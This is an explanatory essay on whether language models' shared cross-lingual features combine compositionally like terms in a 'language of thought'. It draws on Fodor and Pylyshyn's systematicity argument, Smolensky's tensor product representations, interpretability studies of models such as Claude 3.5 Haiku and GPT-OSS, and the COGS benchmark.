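# Compositionality of shared cross-lingual representations in language models

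## What does it mean for shared features to combine like terms in a language of thought?

Language models trained on text in many languages often represent the same meaning with the same internal components, whichever language the text is in. These components are called shared, or cross-lingual, features. A representation is compositional when its meaning follows from the meanings of its parts and the way they are combined, as the meaning of an English sentence follows from its words and grammar. Since the 1970s, some philosophers have argued that human thought is compositional in this way and takes place in a "language of thought" distinct from any spoken language. Shared features resemble the vocabulary of such a language because they represent meanings common to English, French and Chinese. But a language also needs a way to combine its terms, and a model could have shared features without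 having a way to combine them.

### One prompt in three languages

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the sentence *The opposite of "small" is "* and its French and Chinese versions, which use *petit* and 小. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Small* is a single token, while the French *contraire* ("opposite") takes more than one. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers.

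Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. This vector is called the residual stream, and there is one at every token position. If x is the vector at some position before a layer, the vector after it is x + a + m. The term a comes from the layer's attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and m comes from its multi-layer perceptron, which works on each position alone. Attention can carry what earlier layers computed at *small* and *opposite* to the last token, the opening quotation mark. The model uses the final vector at that position to calculate a probability for every possible next token, and a word for "large" in the right language gets the highest probability.

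The individual numbers in these vectors are hard to interpret, and so are the model's neurons, which typically respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features that respond to one recognisable property of the text. A feature is either a direction in the model's activations or a unit that a second network learns from them. Lindsey and colleagues trained a stand-in for the model's perceptron layers with 30 million features, only a few of them active at any moment. On the three prompts, they found features for smallness and for antonyms that were active in every language, and others specific to one language, such as a feature for an opening quotation mark in French. They could also change the operation, the word it applied to and the output language separately.

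They admit that the notion of a feature "remains fuzzy". A feature's label also only summarizes the texts that activate it, and may not hold in other languages. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, found that features labeled with a meaning failed to activate on that meaning up to four times as often in Serbian as in English, even though the sets of features activated by translations overlapped well above chance.

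Still, "opposite" and "small" seem to be two terms that the model combines here to get "large". Whether that description is right depends on what a language of thought is.

### The hypothesis and the principle

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the hypothesis its modern form in his book *The Language of Thought* (1975). Thinking, on this view, takes place in a mental language, often called Mentalese, whose words combine into sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives a deduction as an example: a thinker with the mental sentences *whales are mammals* and *Moby Dick is a whale* goes on to form *Moby Dick is a mammal*. Fodor held that a child must already have Mentalese in order to learn a spoken language. His main argument in 1975 was that it had no serious rival. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*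 reconstructs it, the only remotely plausible theories of cognition were computational, and computation needs a medium of symbols. That argument weakened once neural networks offered a kind of computation without sentences. (The phrase also has an unrelated use. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) it means the human language in which a model writes out its reasoning.)

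The language of thought hypothesis requires a system of representations to have a combinatorial syntax and a compositional semantics. In a combinatorial syntax, representations are either atomic or complex, and the constituents of complex ones are themselves atomic or complex. A constituent must have a meaning of its own. In *John ran and Mary jumped*, *John ran* is a constituent, but *ran and Mary* is not. Fodor added that whenever a complex representation occurs in the mind, its constituents occur too, as real parts of the mental event. Much of the later argument about neural networks depends on this demanding condition.

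The semantic half has a precise form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) takes from the logician Richard Montague. Let m assign a meaning to each expression, and let F be a grammatical rule that builds a complex expression out of parts e₁ to eₖ. The language is compositional if for every such F there is an operation G on meanings such that

m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ)).

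For *Caesar conquered Gaul*, F joins the noun phrase to the verb phrase, and G derives the meaning of the sentence from the meanings of those two phrases. To be a general rule of combination, G must depend only on the meanings of the parts, not on their spelling or on whether anyone has seen the sentence before, and the same G must apply to every sentence that F builds.

The principle of compositionality is easy to satisfy on its own. Janssen proved in 1983 that practically any assignment of meanings becomes compositional if one can choose a new syntax to go with it. So a researcher who calls a model's representations compositional has to specify independently what the parts are and how they combine. Otherwise, no result could count against the claim.

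Things other than languages can also be compositional. A no-left-turn sign combines a red circle, a diagonal bar and a bent arrow, which each mean roughly the same thing in other signs. Maps also have meaningful parts in a meaningful arrangement. But no map is the negation of another map, and most defenders of a language of thought want it to have *not*, *or* and *if*. So a code could be compositional and still be less like a language than they have in mind.

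### From systematicity to structure

One traditional argument for mental structure starts from productivity. People can in principle think indefinitely many different thoughts, and a finite mind could do that only by building them out of reusable parts. The "in principle" is open to dispute, since nobody actually thinks more than a finite number of thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) therefore leaves the point open and argues from a more modest premise. It argues against connectionism, the attempt to model the mind with networks of simple units joined by weighted links. Today's language models descend from those networks.

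Fodor and Pylyshyn begin their argument with language. Anyone who speaks English and understands *John loves the girl* also understands *the girl loves John*. They call this property of speakers' abilities systematicity. Someone memorising a phrase book, by contrast, can learn any line without learning any other.

Constituents would explain systematicity. Suppose a speaker knows that a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase make a sentence, and that *John* and *the girl* are both noun phrases. A speaker who can understand *John loves the girl* can then also understand *the girl loves John*, *John loves John* and *the girl loves the girl*. If every sentence were an unstructured whole, understanding one would no more help with another than knowing the word *rabbit* helps with the word *tree*. The explanation also needs compositionality, because the words must mean roughly the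 same thing in each sentence. Systematicity fails when they don't, as in the idiom *kicked the bucket*, where knowing *kicked* and *bucket* is little help.

The last step extends this reasoning from sentences to thoughts. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so the two mental representations must have the same parts in different arrangements. So mental representations have constituents, and there is a language of thought.

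Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thought, although such a network might implement a symbolic system underneath. They compare two machines that infer A from A&B. The first writes symbols on a tape. Its token of "A&B" literally contains a token of "A", and a single operation, which takes anything of the form P&Q and writes P, covers every case. The second is a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". Only the label has parts, and the network would run the same way under different labels. Spreading the node over many units would not by itself give it constituents, because a pattern over a thousand units may have no portion that means anything on its own. Likewise, a residual stream vector has thousands of numbers in it but may still have no constituents, though there are schemes, such as tensor products, for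 building structure into vectors.

The argument is an inference to the best explanation, and critics dispute both the fact to be explained and the explanation. The philosopher Kent Johnson doubted in 2004 that systematicity extends as far as the argument needs. For example, someone who understands *within an hour* and *without a watch* may not understand *within a watch*. Others think that something besides compositional structure could produce the same pattern of abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now lists large language models as a possible case. If they handle new sentences without processing them compositionally, the inference from ability to structure is much weaker.

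Fodor and Pylyshyn could treat human systematicity as common knowledge, but researchers have to measure it in a language model, and a good score would not show what inside the model produces it.

### Sharing, causal role and combination

Reports of a "universal" code inside language models can conflate three claims: that the same features are active for the same content in several languages, that those features have the same effects in each language, and that they combine by general rules to represent new content.

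A feature's activity on a prompt is only weak evidence that it affects the model's output. In the antonym study, 20 of the 27 features in the multilingual groups were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified causal graphs. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly reports that greater geometric similarity between languages was not enough to ensure that one language's feature values could replace another's without disturbing the model's behaviour (functional interchangeability).

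Combination is a separate matter, as a thought experiment by the philosopher Gareth Evans helps to show. He described a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One speaker might know the twenty words and a rule for joining them, while another might know a hundred separate facts, one for each sentence. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) points out that both speakers know the same language, and that Evans would tell them apart by introducing a new word and seeing what else each of them then understood.

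Suppose a model handles ten names and the verb *loves* in English, French and Chinese. That makes a hundred sentences in each language, counting those in which people love themselves. Suppose also that the model has a hundred internal units, one for each whole sentence, like entries in a trilingual phrase book. Unit 37 activates for *John loves Mary*, *Jean aime Marie* and the Chinese equivalent, and for nothing else. The unit is fully shared across the three languages, and it plays the same causal role in each. If its activity is copied from a French run into an English one, the English run continues as though the model had just read *John loves Mary*. Yet nothing in the model stands for John. *Mary loves John* has a separate unit, 64, which is no more closely related to unit 37 than any other unit is. If unit 64 fails, the model loses that one sentence in all three languages but keeps *John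 loves Mary*.

Giving the model a shared unit for each word is an improvement, but the model still can't tell *John loves Mary* from *Mary loves John*, because both switch on the same three units. It has only 55 distinct patterns for its hundred sentences. One repair is to give each person two units, one as lover and one as beloved. Twenty such units plus one for the verb are enough to tell all hundred sentences apart. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already objected to a proposal of this kind by Geoffrey Hinton. They argued that if "John-agent" and "John-patient" are both atomic, they are no more related to each other than to "has-a-handle", and nothing explains why a mind that has one should have the other.

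Evans's test distinguishes these codes. Suppose the model learns *Zoe loves John*, where *Zoe* is a new name. The whole-sentence code gains only that sentence. The code with separate units for lovers and beloveds gains a unit for Zoe as lover, so it can represent the ten sentences in which Zoe loves someone already known, but not *John loves Zoe*. A code in which the same representation of Zoe can fill either role gains all 21 new sentences. If the model learned the sentence in French and has the English and Chinese forms of the name, a shared code of this last kind should gain the same 21 sentences in those languages too.

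A real model may well combine parts for some contents and store others whole. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it reached the answer partly by first identifying Texas and partly by a shortcut that skipped that step.

### Language-neutral codes and language-like codes

The whole-sentence model has a code that is neutral between languages but is not like a language, just as a map without place names serves French and Chinese readers equally well. Conversely, a model might process English with one set of constituents and rules and French with another, with no features in common, and each set could still count as a language of thought. Defenders of the language of thought hypothesis already allow for more than one such language. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a grey parrot,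 a year-old infant and the adult visual system might each have a different one, with its own atomic concepts and rules of syntax.

Two languages could share their words, word meanings and grammar and still differ in what their sentences mean. The philosopher Zoltán Szabó's example is Crypto-English, which is the same as English except that *Elephants are grey* means that Julius Caesar conquered Gaul, and *Julius Caesar conquered Gaul* means that elephants are grey. Any synonyms of the two sentences swap meanings in the same way. Each language on its own passes the usual test for compositionality, since replacing a word with a synonym never changes what a sentence means. One way to rule out such differences between languages is to require a single function from parts and structure to meaning that holds across all languages.

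The same gap could exist inside a model. It might use the same features for "small" and "opposite" in English and Chinese, and recombine them systematically in both, but join them by different operations in each language. In Montague's terms, the two languages would share the features but not G, and we could not detect the difference by counting shared features.

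## How does a code made of vectors differ from a language made of symbols?

In a written phrase such as *the opposite of small*, each word keeps its letters, and the order shows how the words go together. A language model has only vectors, which are lists of numbers that it combines by adding and multiplying. The result is another vector, and perhaps no part of it corresponds to *opposite* or to *small*. We therefore need to know what composition could mean for vectors before asking whether a model composes the features that its languages share.

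### Marks and magnitudes

Symbols are discrete. A mark is an *A* or it isn't, and a slightly smudged *A* works as well as a clean one. A word's spelling is also a poor guide to its meaning. For example, *cat* looks more like *cot* than like *kitten*. In a vector code, a small change in the numbers gives a slightly different vector, and vectors that point in similar directions can stand for similar things.

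*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) uses NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce written English, to show that a single network can use both styles. NETtalk's output units stood for phonetic features. For the vowel in *we*, the units for "front", "tensed" and "high-frequency" were on and those for "back", "stop" and "nasal" were off. Each unit took part in many sounds, so related sounds had overlapping patterns. The input worked like an alphabet. It had seven slots, for the letter to pronounce and its three neighbours on each side, and each slot had one unit per letter, so *a* was no closer to *e* than to *x*.

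Graded similarity is useful because what a network learns about one vector partly carries over to similar vectors. The drawback is that a vector with an error in it is still a valid vector, so nothing marks the error. Functions that flatten out can partly protect networks from such errors. One is the sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Raising its input from 0 to 1 moves the output from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising it from 8 to 9 changes almost nothing. In *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, Boleda (2025) uses this function to illustrate how a network can be nearly discrete in one place and graded in another. Language seems to require both. English marks the past tense on verbs and never on prepositions, but there may be no fact about whether *frightened* in *the frightened child* is a verb form or an adjective. Boleda argues that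 language models treat much of grammar in a nearly discrete way and word meaning in a graded one. If so, a model made of continuous numbers can still have something like symbols.

Sensitivity to context is harder to reconcile with a language of thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument needs words to mean roughly the same thing in every sentence. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) notes that Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed exceptions such as *good*, whose contribution depends on the noun that follows. In a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, every word depends on its context to some degree, as *good* does. After a few layers, the vector at *bank* in *river bank* includes information that attention brought over from *river*. Some context sensitivity is harmless, provided that the word's vector changes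 in a regular way. But if John's vector changed unpredictably from one sentence to the next, being able to represent John in one sentence wouldn't help a model represent him in others.

### Containing a part and being able to recover it

In *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, the philosopher van Gelder (1989) distinguished two kinds of compositionality that differ in whether a complex representation has to contain its parts. Both start from a stock of primitive types, a usually unlimited set of complex expressions, and rules about which expressions are constituents of which. These do not determine what a complex expression physically looks like.

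In concatenative compositionality, every complex expression literally contains a token of each constituent, as the logical formula *(P&Q)* contains *P*. Functional compositionality requires only general, effective and reliable processes for building an expression from its constituents and for breaking it back down into them.

Van Gelder's example is Gödel numbering, which assigns a number to every formula. Suppose the negation sign has the number 3 and the letter *P* has the number 5. The formula *not-P* then gets the number 2³ × 3⁵, or 1944. Factoring 1944 into primes recovers the exponents 3 and 5, and with them the two constituents. But the numeral 1944 contains neither a 3 nor a 5, and van Gelder points out that no part of it has the flat top that every written 5 has.

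Van Gelder found the same property in neural networks. Jordan Pollack had trained a network to pack sequences of varying length into a fixed set of units and unpack them in the right order. The elements came out reliably, but nothing in the packed pattern looked like a token of any of them. Van Gelder concluded that "representations of structure need not be structured representations". He also thought that defenders of symbols could not dismiss this as a detail of implementation, because their account of thinking relies on the symbols being physically present, and without them something else has to explain what the system does.

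The word "general" in this definition rules out anything that works like a phrase book, with a separate entry for each phrase. A vector code therefore needs a rule that can combine any parts, and simple addition is not good enough.

### A worked example

Let John be the vector (1, 0) and Mary the vector (0, 1). Adding them gives (1, 1) for both *John loves Mary* and *Mary loves John*, because the order of addition makes no difference. (The verb is the same in both sentences and can stay out of the sum.) Adding vectors for the roles, with agent as (1, 0) and patient as (0, 1), doesn't help, because both sentences then come to (2, 2). The sum records that John, Mary, an agent and a patient are all present, but not which of the two people is the agent.

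Smolensky's solution is to multiply each filler by its role before adding. The tensor product of two vectors, written with the sign ⊗, is the table of all products of a number from one and a number from the other. With a row for each number in the filler and a column for each number in the role,

John ⊗ agent = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]

Mary ⊗ patient = [[0, 0], [0, 1]].

The representation of *John loves Mary* is the sum of John ⊗ agent and Mary ⊗ patient, which is [[1, 0], [0, 1]]. For *Mary loves John*, Mary ⊗ agent is [[0, 0], [1, 0]] and John ⊗ patient is [[0, 1], [0, 0]], which add up to [[0, 1], [1, 0]]. The two sentences now have different representations.

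A simple operation called unbinding recovers the parts. Multiplying [[1, 0], [0, 1]] by the agent vector (1, 0) gives (1, 0), which is John. Multiplying [[0, 1], [1, 0]] by the same vector gives (0, 1), which is Mary. Unbinding works for any filler, including a name the system has just learned.

With numbers this simple, each cell of the table stands for one pairing, such as John as agent, so the table looks like the code with separate units for lovers and beloveds that Fodor and Pylyshyn had already criticised. Less tidy vectors show the difference. Let John be (0.6, 0.8), Mary (−0.8, 0.6), agent (0.8, 0.6) and patient (−0.6, 0.8). *John loves Mary* then comes to [[0.96, −0.28], [0.28, 0.96]]. No single cell stands for John or for the agent role, yet multiplying the table by the agent vector still gives (0.6, 0.8), which is John. The code is therefore compositional in van Gelder's functional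 sense but not in his concatenative sense. It also handles context in a regular way, since John contributes a different table as agent than as patient, but the same rule produces both from the same vector.

Unbinding with the role vector itself works here because the two role vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. If the patient vector were (0.6, 0.8) and the agent vector (1, 0), multiplying by the agent vector would return John plus 0.6 of Mary. Multiplying by (1, −0.75) instead would return John alone, because its product with the agent vector is 1 and its product with the patient vector is 0. Zhang and McCoy (2026) note in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that such unbinding vectors always exist if the role vectors are linearly independent, that is, if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

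The same numbers can also illustrate two languages that share features but combine them differently. Suppose a model uses the same vectors for John and Mary in French as in English, but represents agent as (0, 1) and patient as (1, 0) in French. *Jean aime Marie* then produces [[0, 1], [1, 0]], the same table as the English sentence *Mary loves John*.

### The cost in dimensions

A filler of n numbers and a role of m numbers make a table of n × m numbers. With 100 numbers for each filler and 20 for each role, a simple sentence takes 2,000. In *Jane believes that Mary loves John*, the whole inner sentence becomes a filler, and multiplying its 2,000 numbers by another 20 makes 40,000. Each level of nesting multiplies the size of the representation, whereas putting a clause inside a written sentence adds only a few words. For comparison, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural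 Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) examines seven language models whose internal vectors have between 1,600 and 5,376 numbers.

A network can save space by letting vectors overlap. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) gives an example from OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on 20 million lists of moves from the board game Othello. Each of the board's 64 squares is empty, holds a piece of the player to move or holds an opponent's piece, which makes 192 pairings of a square with a state. Lee and colleagues fitted role vectors of 52 numbers to the squares and filler vectors of 2 numbers to the states, so a table of 104 numbers represented the whole board. The squares' vectors have to overlap, because 52 numbers are too few to give each of the 64 squares its own axis. The table still gave the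 right state for 99% of squares.

Researchers call this kind of overlap superposition, meaning that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A plane has only two mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. These features interfere with each other. When only one is active, reading either of the others gives −0.5 instead of 0. A network can remove that error by treating negative readings as zero, but when two features are active, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are active, their vectors cancel out.

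Vectors interfere with each other less in a space with many dimensions. Two random directions among 2,500 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√2,500, or 0.02. If 25 other features are active, their combined interference is around 0.1, which a network can tolerate. If 2,500 are active, it is around 1, as large as the signal. So superposition works well as long as few features are active at once. Smolensky describes a similar limit for tensor products. A network can extract the parts of a structure exactly until the structure exceeds the network's capacity. Beyond that, the representation "saturates gracefully", and accuracy declines as the structure grows. Written language has no such gradual decline, because every word stays legible until the page is full.

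Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies the insides of neural networks, argued in a 2023 note that composition and superposition are in tension. The three directions in the plane show why. Superposition relies on features that rarely occur together, while a compositional code is useful because its parts can occur together in any combination, including new ones. To save space, a network could give every familiar combination its own direction and pack thousands of these close together, but it would then have no place for an unfamiliar combination. Alternatively, it could keep the directions for parts well separated, which lets them combine freely but leaves room for fewer of them. The tension is a matter of degree, since a few parts can overlap slightly in a vector with many dimensions and still combine. But it is a reason to expect trained models to compose some things and store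 others whole.

### Are the parts of a tensor product real causes?

Smolensky developed tensor products in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He thought a network could be systematic without being a symbol system underneath if it could represent *John loves Mary* and *Mary loves John* by rearranging the same vectors. Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990. In a symbol system, they argued, the *A* inside *A&B* can itself cause the system to write *A*. A mathematician can calculate John's vector from the table [[0.96, −0.28], [0.28, 0.96]], but on their view the vector can't cause anything because it isn't actually in the table. Fodor had already stated the general principle as "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation", a slogan quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

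The objection has some mathematical support, because the numbers in a table don't single out one way of dividing it into parts. The simple table for *John loves Mary*, [[1, 0], [0, 1]], is the sum of John ⊗ agent and Mary ⊗ patient. It is also the sum of (0.6, 0.8) ⊗ (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) ⊗ (−0.8, 0.6), and infinitely many other sums give the same table.

The rest of the network could single out one way of writing the table as a sum. If later layers multiply the table by the agent vector and act on the result, then the division into John and Mary describes how the table has its effects, and the other sums don't. Written symbols depend on a reader too, since a token of *A* does nothing until some mechanism responds to its shape. They still differ from vectors, because the ink is on the page before anyone reads it. Whether that matters depends on whether causes have to be separate objects,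 or whether it is enough that changing a cause predictably changes what happens next.

Smolensky replies that causation and explanation belong to different levels. The units and their connections cause the network's behaviour. Roles and fillers describe patterns over many units and explain why that behaviour counts as handling sentences correctly. His 1990 paper accordingly treats an operation such as taking the first item off a list as a mathematical relation between two patterns, with no symbolic procedure that carries it out step by step. *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* (1996) defended this reply, using the division between levels to argue that networks can account for systematicity without implementing a classical symbol system.

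Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, restates Smolensky's position as the view that mental representations are vectors that encode classical trees, the branching diagrams linguists use for sentence structure. He rejects this solution, writing in the paper's subtitle that it still doesn't work. His worry seems to be that if the trees explain systematicity, the explanation belongs to the symbolic theory and the network merely implements it, but if only the units matter, nothing yet explains why they should conform to the trees.

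Fodor is entitled to call a vector code an implementation of symbolic trees if the network never departs from what the trees predict. But the two accounts can make different predictions, because a tree is exact while a vector code suffers from interference. When a network that uses tensor products has too much to hold, it should confuse John with a person whose vector is similar more often than with one whose vector is very different. If such errors occur, the vectors explain something that the trees don't.

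### Symbols don't guarantee systematicity either

Fodor and McLaughlin also argued that connectionist theory can't explain why minds are systematic. Someone could wire a network to represent both *John loves Mary* and *Mary loves John*, but could just as easily wire it to represent only one of them. They wrote that the theory is "absolutely indifferent" between the two designs.

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued that this complaint also applies to symbols. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) summarises his argument, which starts from a Turing machine, the standard idealised model of a computer. The machine has the names *John*, *Mary* and *Jane* and verbs such as *loves*. Its program lets it write *John loves Mary*, *John loves Jane* and *Mary loves Jane*, but none of the reversals. Each sentence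 has real constituents, and its meaning follows from what they mean and how they are combined. The machine is therefore compositional by any ordinary standard, but it still can't represent Mary loving John.

A defender of symbols can add the assumption that the mind's program has no such gaps. Aizawa compares this to a move in ancient astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear opposite the Sun in the sky. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, could match this observation by tying the motion of both planets to the Sun's, but nothing in his system required the tie. In Copernicus's system, the observation follows from the two planets orbiting closer to the Sun than the Earth does. Assuming that the program has no gaps is like adding Ptolemy's tie, and so is assuming that a network has the right wiring. A richer grammar doesn't remove the need for such an assumption. A grammar that can apply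 its rules repeatedly may guarantee that a system with a sentence S also has *not S* and *not not S*, but it doesn't guarantee that the system can swap John and Mary.

Symbols alone don't explain systematicity, as Aizawa argues, even though his machine may be contrived. A program with a general rule for sentences is shorter than one with a rule and a list of exceptions, so a learner that prefers short programs would probably seldom end up with a machine like his. But then the systematicity comes from the learner's preference. Tensor products don't explain systematicity by themselves either. Once a network has a vector for Mary and one for the agent role, their product is mathematically defined, but the network may never compute it. Settling the dispute therefore requires looking at what networks learn, not just showing which codes could be systematic.

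### Fitting roles and fillers to trained models

Smolensky wrote in 1990 that the learning methods of the day were too weak for networks to learn such representations of language on their own. McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, have now tested whether large language models do. They first guess the roles, such as subject, verb and object, and then train a small model to reproduce the network's vectors as closely as possible. The small model has one vector for each filler and one for each role. It multiplies each filler's vector by the vector for its role, adds up the products and converts the total to the size of the network's own vector. After training, they replace the network's vectors with the small model's output. If the network still gives the right answers, the small model has captured the information needed to produce them.

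This may fail, because multiplying and adding vectors is a very restricted way to encode anything. For networks that reverse lists of letters, it failed when the roles were positions counted from the left. When each role gave a letter's distance from both ends of the list, the networks produced the right answer at least 99.98% of the time.

In the language models, McCoy and colleagues first trained a separate decoder to reconstruct a whole sentence from the vector for its final full stop. The decoder perfectly reconstructed simple sentences such as *The spy helped the poet* from the imitation vectors. For sentences with more varied grammar, positions counted from both ends worked much better than grammatical roles. But positions are harder to compare across languages, because translating a sentence from English into Japanese may change which word is fifth from the end while leaving the agent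 the same. All the sentences were in English, so the experiment could not show whether role vectors fitted in one language would work in another.

Grammatical roles did better in a demanding test on GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights. In six tasks covering arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar, McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's vectors for the words of each problem at every layer, then let the model produce the answer. With roles suited to each task, such as "adjective modifying the object", accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task.

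They also edited single parts. Given *The economists stopped the polite tourists*, they subtracted the product for *polite* as an adjective of the object and added the product for *polite* as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS then usually behaved as though the input had been *The polite economists stopped the tourists*. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. Editing only the vectors at a word was nearly enough to change its identity, but changing its role worked much less well unless they also edited the vectors at other words.

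Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that each edit changes every number in a vector, so the experimenters altered the whole vector and the part exists only in their equation. They would be right, and Fodor's condition that the parts must be present remains unmet. But although a vector can be decomposed in endlessly many ways, the edits give a reason to prefer the experimenters' decomposition. It predicts what the model will do when a part changes, which an arbitrary decomposition would not.

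A control experiment by Lee and colleagues shows that a close fit on its own is much weaker evidence. They built artificial board codes by giving each pairing of a square and a state its own random vector, so that the code had no separate representation of squares or of states. A role-filler model fitted to these codes also reached 99% accuracy. About 60% of a square vector's nearest neighbours were also neighbours on the board in the model fitted to OthelloGPT, but not in the one fitted to the artificial codes. Even so, Lee and colleagues decline to claim that OthelloGPT itself represents the board as a tensor product.

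Two further results count against the idea that language models store each pairing separately. Zhang and McCoy built one classifier to read the subject from a model's vectors and another to read the object, using the same filler vectors for both. The two classifiers did about as well as ones trained separately for each role. McCoy and colleagues left certain pairings out when they fitted their vectors, for instance every sentence with *scientist* as the subject, and then tested the fit on those pairings. If the network stored each pairing as an unrelated unit, one could only guess which left-out word goes in which slot. Three left-out pairings can be arranged in six ways, so a guess would be right one time in six. The fitted vectors did clearly better than that in almost every case, though not for GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

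Role and filler vectors never fit a model's vectors completely. Zhang and McCoy's accounted for over 90% of the variation in the vectors of models designed to represent whole sentences, but for the language models they report only that the figure was above 60%. McCoy and colleagues interpret such gaps as a sign that networks approximate symbol structures without exactly having them. As evidence, they cite a test on sentences with varied grammar. The decoder, trained only on the model's real vectors, reconstructed 71% of the sentences from the full-stop vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer, but 96% from imitations built from role and filler vectors. They think the imitations are a cleaner version of a structure that is noisy in the model. A simpler reason may also be that the imitations are built directly from the sentence's words and positions, some of which the model's own vector may have lost.

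These results don't show that a network can handle combinations that are new to it. McCoy and colleagues withheld pairings from their own fitting procedure, but not from the networks' training. Earlier work by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen had found that networks trained on sentences with *hedgehog* only as a subject often made errors when it appeared as an object. One possible explanation is that training produces regular representations only for the combinations in the training data. McCoy and colleagues compare this to a table of word vectors in which *king* minus *man* plus *woman* is close to *queen*. If *queen* had never occurred in training, the other three vectors would still give the right position, but the table would have no useful entry there. A network with this limitation would have compositional representations but still fail Evans's test with a new name.

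## How do researchers test what a model represents and whether it uses it?

Evans's test with a new word depends only on which other sentences the speaker then understands. Researchers can test a network in the same way, without examining its internal workings. Success is stronger evidence when the test sentences differ more from those in the network's training data.

### Three levels of systematicity

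*Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning* (Hadley, 1992) distinguishes three levels of systematicity. A weakly systematic network can handle new sentences if every word occurred in the same grammatical position in training. For example, after training on *John loves Mary*, *Jim loves John* and *Mary loves Jim*, it can handle *Mary loves John*, because the training sentences included Mary as a subject and John as an object. A quasi-systematic network can also handle sentences inside other sentences, such as *Bob knows that Mary saw Tom*, but only if its training included Tom as the object of a simple sentence, such as *Jane saw Tom*. A strongly systematic network can handle words in positions where they never occurred in training.

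Hadley argued that even young children are strongly systematic. A girl who is told *this is an otter* may soon say that the otter is chasing another one, although she has never heard *otter* as a subject. Networks of the time had passed only easier tests. St. John and McClelland, for instance, trained one to work out who did what to whom in sentences built from ten nouns and ten verbs, with an active and a passive form of each verb. After training on 1,750 of the 2,000 possible sentences, it interpreted 97% of the other 250 correctly. But each noun comes first in 200 of the 2,000 sentences, so a noun could have never come first in training only if all 200 of those sentences were in the test set. That is extremely unlikely if St. John and McClelland chose the test sentences at random, as Hadley assumed, so the test probably required only weak systematicity.

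A code with one unit for John as lover and another for John as beloved could pass that test, because the network would learn both units for every name during training. It would fail a test of strong systematicity, where a name appears in a role for which the network has no unit.

Hadley's levels are hard to apply to large language models because researchers rarely know exactly which sentences were in a model's training data. Vegner and colleagues suggest limiting claims of strong systematicity to models that researchers have trained themselves.

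### How an answer format changed the scores

The errors with *hedgehog* come from *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020), a larger benchmark in which networks are trained to translate English sentences into logical formulas. In the formula for *Mia ate a cake*, eat.agent(x_1, Mia) makes Mia the one who eats, eat.theme(x_1, x_3) links the eating to the thing eaten, and cake(x_3) identifies that thing as a cake. The variables x_1 and x_3 stand for the eating and the cake, and their numbers are the positions of *ate* and *cake* in the sentence, counting from 0. The networks got 96–99% of new sentences right when the sentences were of familiar kinds, but only 16–35% when the sentences combined familiar words or structures in new ways.

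Some of these combinations put a word in a new role, which *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes as filling in a fixed template. Others required new structures. For example, phrases like *the cake on the plate* appeared only as objects in training but as subjects in the test. Several later networks scored above 90% on the template-filling sentences but 0% on these modified subjects. Networks therefore seemed unable to do basic semantic composition.

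Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, traced much of the failure to the format of the formulas. COGS counts an answer as correct only if it matches the expected formula symbol for symbol, and every variable starts with "x_", which adds nothing to the meaning. When they deleted this prefix, a small transformer's accuracy rose from 62.4% to 81.1% on sentences whose object was a name it had seen in training only as an isolated word. The prefix had probably led the network to expect an *x* after a comma, even where a name belonged. In the training formulas, a comma came before *x* 44,846 times, but before *Emma*, the most common name, only 4,279 times.

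Deeply nested sentences had a similar problem. The networks were trained on sentences with up to two levels of nesting and tested on sentences with three to twelve. Deeper sentences are longer, so their formulas needed variable numbers that were missing from the training data. Wu and colleagues added these numbers by joining existing training sentences end to end, without any deeper nesting. The networks then beat all published results on the nested sentences.

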